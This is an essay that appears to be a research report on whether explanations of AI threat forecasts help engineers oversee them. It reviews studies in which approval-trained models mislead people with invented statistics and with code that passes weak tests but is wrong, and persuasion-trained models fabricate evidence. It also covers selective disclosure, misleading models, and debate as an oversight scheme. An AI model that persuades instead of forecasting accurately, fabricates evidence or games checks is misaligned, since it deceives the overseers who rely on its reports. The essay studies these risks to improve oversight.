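| What students saw | Overall accuracy | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
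| AI answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The AI's explanations clearly helped here. Students followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Their accuracy was 72.5%, compared with the AI's own 60%, so they improved on its answers by reading critically. They still failed to correct more than half of its errors. The probabilities were of little use on these questions because the AI was often very confident when it was wrong.

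### Good explanations of bad answers

People can be swayed even on subjects they know well. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible people found various answers to common-sense questions, from 1 for impossible to 5 for very likely. GPT-4o had written an argument for or against each answer. Arguments for wrong answers raised those answers' average rating by almost half a point, but arguments for right answers lowered theirs, by 0.26 points in one set of questions and 0.44 in the other. The researchers suggest that arguing that an obvious answer is plausible makes readers wonder whether it is only plausible.

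This evidence is limited because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study and, in one of the two sets, the overall shift from favourable arguments was not statistically significant (p = .069). How the arguments worked is still relevant to threat forecasts. They described circumstances in which the answer would be true, but added no evidence about the situation. For example, a dropped glass is more likely to bounce if it lands on a trampoline, but there was no trampoline in the question. Similarly, a rationale could describe how a blocked drain would raise the water pressure inside a dam until part of it slid away. This makes a collapse easier to imagine, but it is not evidence that the drain is blocked.

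An earlier study, *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), asked language models to explain incorrect answers. The explanations made these answers look correct to both people and other models, often by reframing the question or selecting convenient details. The models were following instructions, so the study doesn't show that they mislead people unprompted. But a system that forecasts first and explains afterwards also has to justify an incorrect answer whenever its forecast is wrong.

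*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of numerical forecasts, using AI judges instead of people. A statistical model predicted the weekly electricity use of a household near Paris. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, turned a list of each input's effect on the forecast into a written explanation. The same two models then acted as judges in five tasks, making 2,730 judgements in total.

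In one task, the judges had to estimate how far off each forecast was. They chose the right range 41.7% of the time without the explanation and 39.2% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the other tasks. Lukassen and colleagues also gave the judges mismatched explanations, which described a different week's forecast. On a five-point scale, the judges' average confidence was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the mismatched one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever its content. That is plausible, but the increases were small, and the one for mismatched explanations narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .051).

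The most worrying result came from forecasts based on corrupted data. The researchers replaced the household's recent electricity use with figures that were too low for winter or too high for summer, and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges caught 30% of the bad forecasts when they saw no explanation, but only 15% when they saw one. The explanations described how the false figures had led to the forecast as if the figures were correct.

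This seems to conflict with the experience of Rudin's team in New York, where readable models helped people find errors in the data. Two differences may explain the conflict. Lukassen and colleagues' judges had only the figures and general knowledge about energy use, whereas an engineer may remember that somebody replaced a gauge in March. The judges also saw all the inputs and their effects in both conditions, so the written explanation gave them no new evidence. Without an explanation, an engineer might have no way to find out that the forecast depended on that gauge. The experiment is therefore better evidence about adding written explanations to data readers already have than about requiring reasons from a system that would otherwise give only a number.

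### When checking is easier than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer, which would account for why explanations help in some experiments and not in others.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. A person must decide whether to believe an AI's claim that there is a way through. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI marks its route, the person can trace the line in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are quick to check even though finding one may take an enormous amount of time.

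They sorted 29 comparisons from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed this kind of checking, then looked at whether the person and AI together did better than either alone.

| Did the explanation allow checking? | Did the team beat both the person and the AI? | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but also without the explanation | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The five successes involved trivia, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions that people could discuss with the AI. In most of the failures, the explanations showed how much each input had influenced the AI. Someone who learns that a defendant's age counted heavily towards a prediction, for instance, can't tell from that whether the defendant will reoffend.

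A related theory is that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort against the benefit. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), the source of the maze study, predicts that explanations reduce blind trust more when the task is harder, because they then save more effort. It also predicts less blind trust when an explanation is easier to understand and when the reward for a correct answer is larger. On this view, people who accept a wrong answer may have decided that checking it wasn't worth the effort. With $2 billion at stake, the dam's engineers would have a strong reason to check, so unwillingness to make the effort is unlikely to be their main problem.

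The table fits Fok and Weld's theory perfectly, but this is weaker support than it seems, because they could see the published results when they decided which explanations allowed checking. The later experiments are a fairer test, and most agree with the theory. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, no explanation could let a reader verify that a particular student had passed, and explanations didn't improve accuracy. In the visual puzzles, everything needed to check the answer was on the page, but students had to translate sentences back into shapes to use it. Cohen and colleagues suggest this extra work is one reason the written explanations didn't help.

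The LSAT results are harder to reconcile with the theory. Fok and Weld classified a 2021 study of logical reasoning as not allowing verification. Cohen and colleagues reused expert explanations from that study, and those explanations did much less for accuracy than the AI's own. Perhaps the AI's explanations made the arguments easier to check and the experts' did not. If so, the results are consistent with the theory, but whether people can check an answer depends on how the explanation is written as well as on the task. The theory would also be hard to refute if researchers could decide that an explanation was checkable after seeing that it had worked. They could avoid this by timing how long people take to solve each problem and to check each explanation, then using those times to predict where explanations will help.

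### Where threat forecasts fall

Checking a threat forecast involves tasks from both ends of this range. Confirming that a seepage reading exists is like checking a trivia answer against a trusted source. Deciding whether the readings justify 60% is more like predicting share prices or reoffending. Fok and Weld's table has 21 comparisons in which explanations didn't let the team beat both the person alone and the AI alone, and these include every comparison that involved forecasting such an outcome.

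How easily engineers can check a forecast depends largely on how the evidence is distributed. If the forecast depends on a hole in the foundation, finding the hole may have required a survey of the whole dam, but the engineers can check it by looking at one sonar image, much as with the maze. For the dam with twenty weak signs, confirming each sign doesn't confirm the forecast of 66%. The engineers would still have to work out how much weight the signs deserve together, which is the original forecasting problem, so even with the explanation, checking the forecast is no easier than making it.

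Readers can sometimes judge an AI's forecast by its explanation even when the AI is much better at forecasting than they are. Someone who could never find a way through a maze the size of a football pitch could still follow a marked route, and according to the theory, explanations are especially valuable in such cases. A superhuman forecaster might likewise notice one decisive fact among millions of records and point it out to people who would never have found it. Judging the forecast becomes difficult when the AI's advantage comes from weighing many facts better than people can.

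Fok and Weld also point out that checking may work for only one of the possible answers. A single valid route proves that there is a way through a maze, but it takes more than one blocked route to prove that there is none. Similarly, a hole in the foundation can justify an alarm about a dam, while no single reading can show that the dam is safe. If the engineers fear a collapse and the system puts the risk at 0.1%, it may be unable to give them anything comparable to the sonar image, even if its forecast is right.

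Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to whether an explanation improves decisions. That is reasonable for the sonar image and for a maze, where a route is valid however the AI found it. But faithfulness matters when the engineers can't verify the forecast from the rationale and have to rely partly on the system's judgement.

Explanations that nobody can check could still help by persuading people to trust a reliable system. The AI systems in Marusich's and Cohen's experiments were wrong in roughly a quarter to two-fifths of cases, so following them more often meant accepting more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Suppose instead that the dam system's 60% forecasts are well calibrated. Fifty such alarms would include about thirty real ones, and acting on them all would cost $2 billion and prevent $60 billion in damage. An explanation that persuaded hesitant engineers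 to trust the system would be very valuable. But the engineers would need to see a good track record to know that the system deserved this trust, and if they had seen one, they could act on the forecast probability alone. Fok and Weld make a similar point about AI that outperforms people. If explanations only produce blind trust, the person provides no meaningful oversight, and the AI might as well act by itself.

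## How could an explanation requirement select for persuasiveness?

Tournament forecasters earned their scores mostly by being accurate, whether or not anyone found their reasons convincing. Under an explanation requirement, a warning leads to action only if readers accept its rationale. The people who build, run and buy forecasting systems then have a reason to favour rationales that readers accept, but readers are poor judges of accuracy. They could unintentionally end up with systems that are better at convincing engineers than at forecasting dam failures.

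### Three routes

The most direct route is training on human approval. Developers commonly ask people to rate or compare a language model's outputs, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments, and then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If engineers rate rationales for dam forecasts, training reinforces whatever earned their approval, which might be a clear account of the seepage or just a confident tone.

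After training, a system can also pick its most convincing draft. For example, it might write ten rationales and submit the one that a reward model predicts readers will like best. An operator might turn this feature on just to get clearer writing.

Institutions can also select for persuasiveness through their choice of which systems to keep. An operator that tries several systems will probably renew the contracts of those whose warnings its engineers act on. If the engineers reject most of a system's warnings, it will look useless even if the warnings were right. A system that happens to write convincingly will therefore tend to be kept, even though nobody trained it to write that way.

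None of these routes requires an intention to deceive. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that rewarding outputs people find helpful could make AI tools for conceptual research persuasive instead of truthful, because people can't easily tell a clarifying idea from a merely satisfying one. Forethought worries less about forecasting, because developers can measure its accuracy, but says the problem may return where the right answer exists but is hard to get, as with very long-run forecasts. The right answer is also hard to get for forecasts of rare and preventable disasters.

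### Picking the best of ten

If the ratings of a system's drafts follow a bell curve, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If ratings correlate with accuracy at *r*, picking the highest-rated draft raises accuracy by an average of 1.54*r* standard deviations. The correlations that Karvetski and colleagues found for human ratings give these gains:

| What people rated | *r* | Gain in accuracy | Gain in rating |
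|---|---|---|---|
| Single rationales, IARPA tournament | .07 | 0.11 | 1.54 |
| Single rationales, team experiment | .19 | 0.29 | 1.54 |
| Many rationales per forecaster, IARPA tournament | .40 | 0.62 | 1.54 |

At a correlation of .07, selection improves the rating 14 times as much as the accuracy. An operator who chose among ten systems by their average ratings over many rationales would do better, as the last row shows.

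Even the first row shows a gain, so mild selection by readers' ratings need not make forecasts worse, but it does make the winning rationale look much better than the forecast is. The correlations also compare forecasts by different people. If all ten drafts support the same 60% forecast, its accuracy is the same whichever draft is chosen, and selection only makes it more persuasive.

The larger danger is that *r* itself will fall as systems adapt. In a simple model, the rating is the sum of two independent parts, one reflecting accuracy and the other everything else that readers like. A correlation of .07 means the second part varies about 14 times as much as the first. Training can therefore raise ratings mainly through the second part, by making rationales longer or more fluent. Once a system's rationales differ mostly in length and fluency, *r* is close to zero.

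The relationship between ratings and accuracy turns negative if the features that please readers tend to come with worse forecasts. In this model, a correlation of −.07 between the two parts is enough to cancel the original relationship, and anything stronger reverses it. Extreme confidence could have this effect, since tournament raters barely penalised it even though it was a sign of poor forecasts. If a system learned that certainty makes a better story and raised its forecasts to match, its ratings would rise while its accuracy fell. Limited space also creates a conflict, because a sentence about a recently replaced gauge takes the place of one about a famous collapse.

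This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Rewarding accuracy as well would counteract the effect, but there are few outcomes against which to measure the accuracy of threat forecasts.

### How much an accepted warning is worth

Suppose that a system issues 10,000 warnings and 1% of them are real, meaning that the harm will occur unless someone acts. Engineers accept 95% of the real ones. If they accept a share *f* of the false ones, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an accepted warning is real:

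0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × *f*).

| False warnings accepted | Real warnings among those accepted | False warnings among those accepted | Chance that an accepted warning is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 20% | 95 | 1,980 | 4.6% |
| 95% | 95 | 9,405 | 1% |

Even if readers catch 95% of false warnings, five in six of the warnings they accept are false, because false warnings are so much more common than real ones. If they accept false warnings as readily as real ones, they learn nothing from the explanation, and the probability that an accepted warning is real stays at 1%.

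Acting on these warnings can still be worthwhile, since the dam's operators break even at 2%. They reach that point when the engineers accept about 47% of false warnings. If the engineers accept more than that, acting on every accepted warning costs more than it saves.

A system can get many more false warnings accepted by writing several drafts of each and picking the most persuasive. If readers would accept any one draft for a false warning 5% of the time, and their reactions to different drafts are independent, the chance that they would accept at least one of ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. A system that could predict which draft would succeed would therefore get 40% of its false warnings accepted, along with nearly all of its real ones. Only about 2.5% of accepted warnings would then be real. The 40% is an upper limit because reactions to different drafts are not fully independent (an engineer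 who remembers the replaced gauge would reject all ten) and no reward model predicts readers perfectly.

### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first clear demonstration that ordinary approval training can produce models that mislead people. The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run tests on it. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

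The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other with one built from ChatbotArena, a public site where users compare chatbots' answers. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitates how the students checked programs. The table gives the results before and after training.

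| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, ChatbotArena reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved of their outputs more often. With the task-specific reward, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than random guessing.

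The untrained question-answering model's arguments also contained invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical, and the arguments sometimes supported one answer and then the other. The trained model's arguments were consistent and contained invented statistics that fitted its answer. In programming, training made the model's code harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests. One of the trained model's programs passed all of those tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's, but it was written more clearly and a student found that it was wrong with the first test.

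Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less than under approval training, which suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the increase. Rewarding correctness didn't produce good explanations, though. On the reading task, the arguments became unconvincing because the training didn't reward them, and people often answered that they were unsure.

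The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and the dam's engineers would have an afternoon rather than the students' ten minutes. But lack of effort doesn't explain the students' errors, because they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's. If the engineers still accepted 95% of real warnings, but their acceptance of false ones rose as much as the students' acceptance of wrong programs, the chance that an accepted warning was real would fall from 3.1% to just under the 2% break-even point.

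Unlike a sneaky prover, these models were not instructed to defend wrong answers, which may make the problem harder to detect. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used one to identify, almost perfectly, the flawed programs written by a model they had trained to sabotage its code. On the model trained for approval, the probe did little better than guessing. If a model can produce misleading rationales without intending to mislead, engineers can't rely on detecting that intention inside it.

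### Training to persuade

Approval training rewards persuasion only indirectly, but other researchers have selected for it deliberately. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 19 models could change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. The researchers then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, mostly using another AI whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

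One experiment tested draft selection almost exactly as described above. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 replies, and a reward model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, choosing replies this way moved opinions 2.3 percentage points further and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The gain in persuasion was smaller for leading commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

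Hackenburg and colleagues found that instructing AI models to use facts and evidence persuaded people more than any other strategy they tried, including storytelling and moral appeals. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But when one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training produced 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or six to seven claims, were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, of which 16.0%, or about one, were inaccurate.

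This experiment can't show whether selecting for persuasion makes forecasts worse, because political opinions have no outcome to score. It does show how a rule requiring more evidence could backfire. A system can comply by making more claims, and the quantity may impress readers before they have checked any.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much stronger effect when they trained models only to change a reader's belief. They used historical trials from London's Old Bailey court. A small language model played the prosecutor and could use only a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could tell when it made something up. Another AI played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict after each of three exchanges. Almost all of the prosecutor's reward came from raising that probability.

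Against a juror who began at 10%, the trained prosecutors raised the probability by 86 percentage points, compared with 49 and 37 for the two models before training. The number of fabricated claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. Prosecutors trained against a stubborn juror invented evidence in nearly every trial, compared with 73% of trials for those trained against a neutral juror. Making readers harder to convince is therefore not a safeguard by itself if the reward depends only on convincing them.

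Some of the fabrication seems to have been unintentional. When the researchers asked models whether fabricated claims were true, those with more training were worse at recognising that the claims were false. Teaching the models to recognise fabrications made them close to perfect on that test but hardly changed how often they used misleading or coercive tactics. Listing the forbidden tactics in the instructions also failed to prevent their use during training, and some models mentioned the list in their reasoning but used the tactics anyway.

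Penalising these tactics worked better and more than halved their number, but the models also became less persuasive than those trained without penalties. Coercive language fell more than distortion of the evidence, although distortion is the greater danger in a rationale. The penalties depended on a judge that could compare every claim with a complete list of evidence. Engineers could have such a list for a dam's gauge readings, but hardly for everything a general-purpose AI has read.

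These were small models persuading another AI, and people may be harder to persuade. When Palta and colleagues showed language models arguments for wrong answers that had swayed people, the models' plausibility ratings rose by 0.8 to 1.0 points, roughly twice as much as people's. If developers use AI judges instead of engineers to choose drafts, those judges may therefore reward arguments that a person would reject.

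### Whether institutions would notice

An institution could correct its choice of system if its staff noticed that convincing warnings kept turning out false. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people notice when an AI adviser is repeatedly wrong. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. The researchers assigned the adviser an answer to argue for on each question, which was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

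When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one, which was always wrong, 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people trusted the helpful adviser no more than the unhelpful one.

Feedback did not fully protect them either. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded students to switch answers on the fifth question 61% of the time. The researchers had chosen a question on which each student was unsure, and estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The students realised that this adviser was often wrong, but couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or had been told to mislead them.

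The dam's engineers would be more like the participants who got no feedback, because once they take a precaution, they can't tell whether the warning was true. A false warning looks like a success if they accept it and an error if they reject it. A system can therefore look more accurate, without forecasting any better, if they accept more of its false warnings.

Forethought calls a related danger "trust lock-in". People adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that others have adopted, so an early but mediocre system could keep its position after better ones appear. It might also recommend itself over its rivals. If engineers used the same system to evaluate competing forecasts, they might never see a convincing case for replacing it.

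### Misleading with true facts

Fact-checking would catch the invented statistics in these experiments, but a rationale can also mislead by including only some of the true facts. Suppose a system that forecasts dam failures looks for forty minor warning signs. Each is present at 65% of the dams that go on to fail and at 50% of the others, and the signs are independent within each group. Each sign present multiplies the odds of failure by 0.65/0.50 = 1.3, and each sign absent multiplies them by 0.35/0.50 = 0.7.

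A typical safe dam has twenty of the forty signs. If 1% of dams fail, counting both the present and the absent signs multiplies the odds of failure by 1.3²⁰ × 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.15, which lowers the risk to about 0.15%. A rationale that lists only the twenty present signs appears to multiply the odds by 190 and justify a forecast of 66%. An engineer who visited the dam could confirm all twenty and would find nothing false in the rationale.

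Economic theory offers some reassurance about selective disclosure. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses a salesman who can withhold information about a product but can't lie about it. A salesman with the best product will show the evidence for it. Buyers then know that a salesman who shows nothing doesn't have the best product, so a salesman with the second-best product gains by showing evidence too. The same reasoning applies to each lower quality in turn, until buyers assume that a salesman who shows nothing has the worst product. Milgrom proved that when buyers can tell that something is missing and respond sensibly, the salesman discloses everything relevant to their decision.

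This theory can be useful even if the system forecasting threats to a dam doesn't want anything. Selecting rationales by how often readers accept them can favor the same facts a salesman would choose. Engineers who follow the theory would notice that the rationale cites only eight of the ten seepage gauges, and would assume that the other two contradict the forecast.

The result fails if the reader can take in only some of the evidence. For that case, Milgrom found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports only the most favourable items that fit, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst of them. In the dam example, a rationale with room for five signs would list five that are present. Engineers who forgot about the other thirty-five would calculate 3.6% and lower the reservoir. But almost every dam has at least five of the forty signs, so engineers who allowed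 for the selection would learn almost nothing about this dam and stay at 1%.

It also fails if readers don't know what evidence exists. Someone who knows there are ten gauges can ask about the two an explanation omits, but nobody can list everything an AI might have found in several thousand dam records. A fact may be missing because the system hid it, ignored it or never had it, and an engineer who assumed the worst about every possible omission would reject every warning.

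People may also be less suspicious than the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple laboratory game in which a sender could disclose information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, which threat forecasts seldom provide.

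A more capable AI may also be better at finding misleading selections of information. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) proved that choosing which information to disclose, or how to frame it, to raise someone's belief is NP-complete, so a successful selection can be much harder to find than to check. Checking only confirms that the selection raises the reader's belief, which may still be false. The difficulty of finding one limits human persuaders more than it would limit a system that can try millions of combinations.

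### Misleading with a choice of model

A rationale could disclose every fact and still mislead through its interpretation. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies persuaders who can't change the data but can propose a model of how the data arose. Its example is an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. A comparable case is a dam that passed an annual seepage test twice and then failed it three times.

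Suppose the chance of failing the test is the same every year and that, before any tests, every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After three failures in five tests, the expected chance of failing next year is (3 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 57%. An AI might instead argue in its rationale that a flood damaged the dam after the second test, so only the last three results, all failures, count. The forecast then becomes (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%.

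The flood story also fits the record better. These five results, in this order, have a probability of 1.7% if the chance never changed and 8.3% if it changed after the second test. A reader who judges only by fit will favor the flood story by a factor of 5, even if the flood did no harm. In that case, the engineers could confirm the date of the flood, the test results and the arithmetic, and still accept a forecast that is 23 points too high.

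Part of this advantage comes from choosing the date of the change after seeing the results. The change could have come after any of the first four tests, and averaging over those possibilities reduces the factor from 5 to about 2.3. Readers could make that correction if they thought of it, but Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that they don't. They also assume that readers don't come up with their own models, though their main results hold when readers are warier of biased persuaders. More data doesn't necessarily help, because a longer record offers more points at which to claim that something changed, and most old dams have had a flood, a repair or a new contractor that could be cited as the change.

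This kind of persuasion has limits. A model that fits the data very well makes them unsurprising, and unsurprising data shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that nobody could use one successful free throw to convince people that a player is the next LeBron James, since ordinary players make free throws all the time. Similarly, a system would struggle to justify a 60% forecast from a patch of green grass below the dam. It would have more freedom with a complicated record that the engineers find hard to explain.

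### When the truth is persuasive

Sound arguments and real evidence also persuade people, which limits the harm from selecting for persuasiveness. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts and evidence. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims also had no extra persuasive effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The models may have made more false claims because they ran out of true ones, in which case a system with good evidence would have little to gain from inventing more. In the Old Bailey experiment, logical appeals were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief.

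Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI could both promote and debunk conspiracy theories. Debunking produced more of the large changes in belief, and later corrections could undo the effect of promotion. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. A developer could easily give a forecasting system the same instruction. This would discourage invented evidence, but the system could follow the instruction and still list only the twenty signs that are present, or explain a forecast that it mistakenly treats as correct.

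People can also reject some bad explanations on their own. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment by Ambuehl and Thysen in which participants were remarkably good at discarding models that contradicted the data. That would not rule out the flood story, which contradicts none of the data. Jones and colleagues found that true arguments had an advantage over false ones only when participants were already very confident of their answers. An engineer who is sure that somebody replaced the gauge in March may therefore resist a false account of the seepage, but be as easily persuaded as anyone else by a false account of an unfamiliar radar signal.

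Other features can make true and false arguments alike more persuasive. *ARGUS* (2026) analysed about 963,000 comments from online arguments and found that comments were more likely to change someone's mind if they told stories or were longer. The study was observational, so better arguers may simply have told more stories, although the analysis allowed for differences between authors.

The harm from selecting for persuasiveness therefore depends on the available evidence. If there is a decisive fact, such as a hole in the foundation, the most convincing draft will probably describe it, so favouring persuasive rationales helps the engineers find it. If the forecast rests on twenty weak signs, the drafts can differ only in how well they hide the gap between the forecast and what the engineers can check, and selection favours the draft that hides it best.

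## Does having a second AI argue the other side solve the problem?

A rationale that lists only the signs of an approaching collapse can mislead the engineers because they don't know what it leaves out. A second AI with the same data could point out the omissions, and would have an incentive to do so if it were rewarded for changing their minds. This is the idea behind debate, an oversight scheme in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train systems that know more than the people supervising them.

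Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong. A rule that only requires an AI to explain its forecast is closer to consultancy, because the AI that makes the forecast also writes the only argument for it.

### The rules and the reasoning behind them

In Irving and colleagues' version, both AIs answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one AI can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to lie, but most experiments assign one AI to each side.

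The scheme depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, both AIs do best by being honest. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether the assumption holds for a given kind of question.

"AI Safety via Debate" compares the judge to a beginner watching two experts play the board game Go. The beginner can't tell whether a move is good, because that depends on an enormous tree of possible replies, but can count the score at the end. One game between strong players is evidence about the whole tree. A debate similarly follows one line of argument until it reaches a point the judge can decide.

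Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes this more precise. Let *H* be a judge that can do only quick calculations. If one AI offers an argument *x* about a question *q*, the judge can handle questions of the form "is there an *x* that *H* accepts?" If a second AI can reply with *y*, the question becomes "is there an *x* that *H* accepts whatever *y* is?" Further rounds give

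∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …),

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". With enough rounds, this covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time.

For example, suppose an AI states how many prime numbers have at most 100 binary digits, which is too many for a judge to count. The opponent can ask for separate totals for the lower and upper halves, and if the overall total is false, at least one of those must be false too. The opponent picks a half with a false total and asks again. After about a hundred rounds, the two AIs disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

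The proof assumes that both AIs argue perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, identified 59.4% of digits when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a false digit in advance. An institution that holds debates should therefore make each side state its forecast before arguing.

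### A debate about the dam

Suppose one system gives the dam a 60% chance of failing by 30 April and another gives it 6%. The first argues that seepage has risen a third since January. The second replies that somebody replaced the gauge in March. The first points out that readings also rose on two neighbouring gauges that nobody touched. The second answers that the reservoir was higher in March, and seepage rises with the water level. The first shows that seepage is still up 20% after adjusting for that.

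The engineers can settle all of this from the maintenance log and the gauge records. Without the second system, they might never have thought to ask about the water level.

The systems then disagree about what a 20% rise means. The first cites 20 earth dams of the same age with a similar rise, 12 of which failed. The second cites 100 dams of all kinds with a similar rise, 6 of which failed. Both counts are correct, so the engineers have to decide which group this dam belongs with. More rounds might help, for instance if the second system showed that its opponent had picked the 20 dams after seeing which ones failed. But eventually the systems run out of facts to offer, and the engineers still have to choose between the groups, which is a large part of the original forecasting problem.

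Debate should work well against selective evidence. In the earlier example of a safe dam with twenty of forty warning signs, a rationale that listed only those twenty seemed to justify a forecast of 66%. An opponent could win by listing the twenty absent signs, which lowers the forecast to 0.15%. The opponent could also point out that a story about flood damage fits the test results so well partly because somebody chose the date of the change afterwards.

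Forecasts require some changes to the rules, though. In the original game, a debater can win by refuting just one of the other side's points, which keeps debates short. For the dam with twenty weak signs, showing that one sign is worthless lowers the forecast only from 66% to 60%, so the better forecaster could lose because of a minor error. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. They warn that people often find such probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

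Rewarding debaters for winning also distorts the probabilities they give. *Debate update* (2020) gives the example of an event with a 98% chance. A debater who says 99.99% will look better than one who says 98% whenever the event happens, which is 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore score debaters with a rule that, like the Brier score, rewards accurate probabilities. This works only if there is an outcome or a trusted judgement to score against, and the dam's operators have neither before the deadline.

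### Experiments with a text the judge could not see

Researchers first tested debates between people, using reading-comprehension questions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments from 2022 in which debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

Longer debates did better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to debate questions about science-fiction stories. The judge, who had not read the story, chose between two answers. Debaters could quote short passages, and the software marked genuine quotations so the judge could trust them.

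Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). On average, they saw only 3.5% of the story during a debate. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, often by withholding the passage that would have settled the question. This didn't work in a debate, because the opponent could quote the passage. Judges were still overconfident after debates. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

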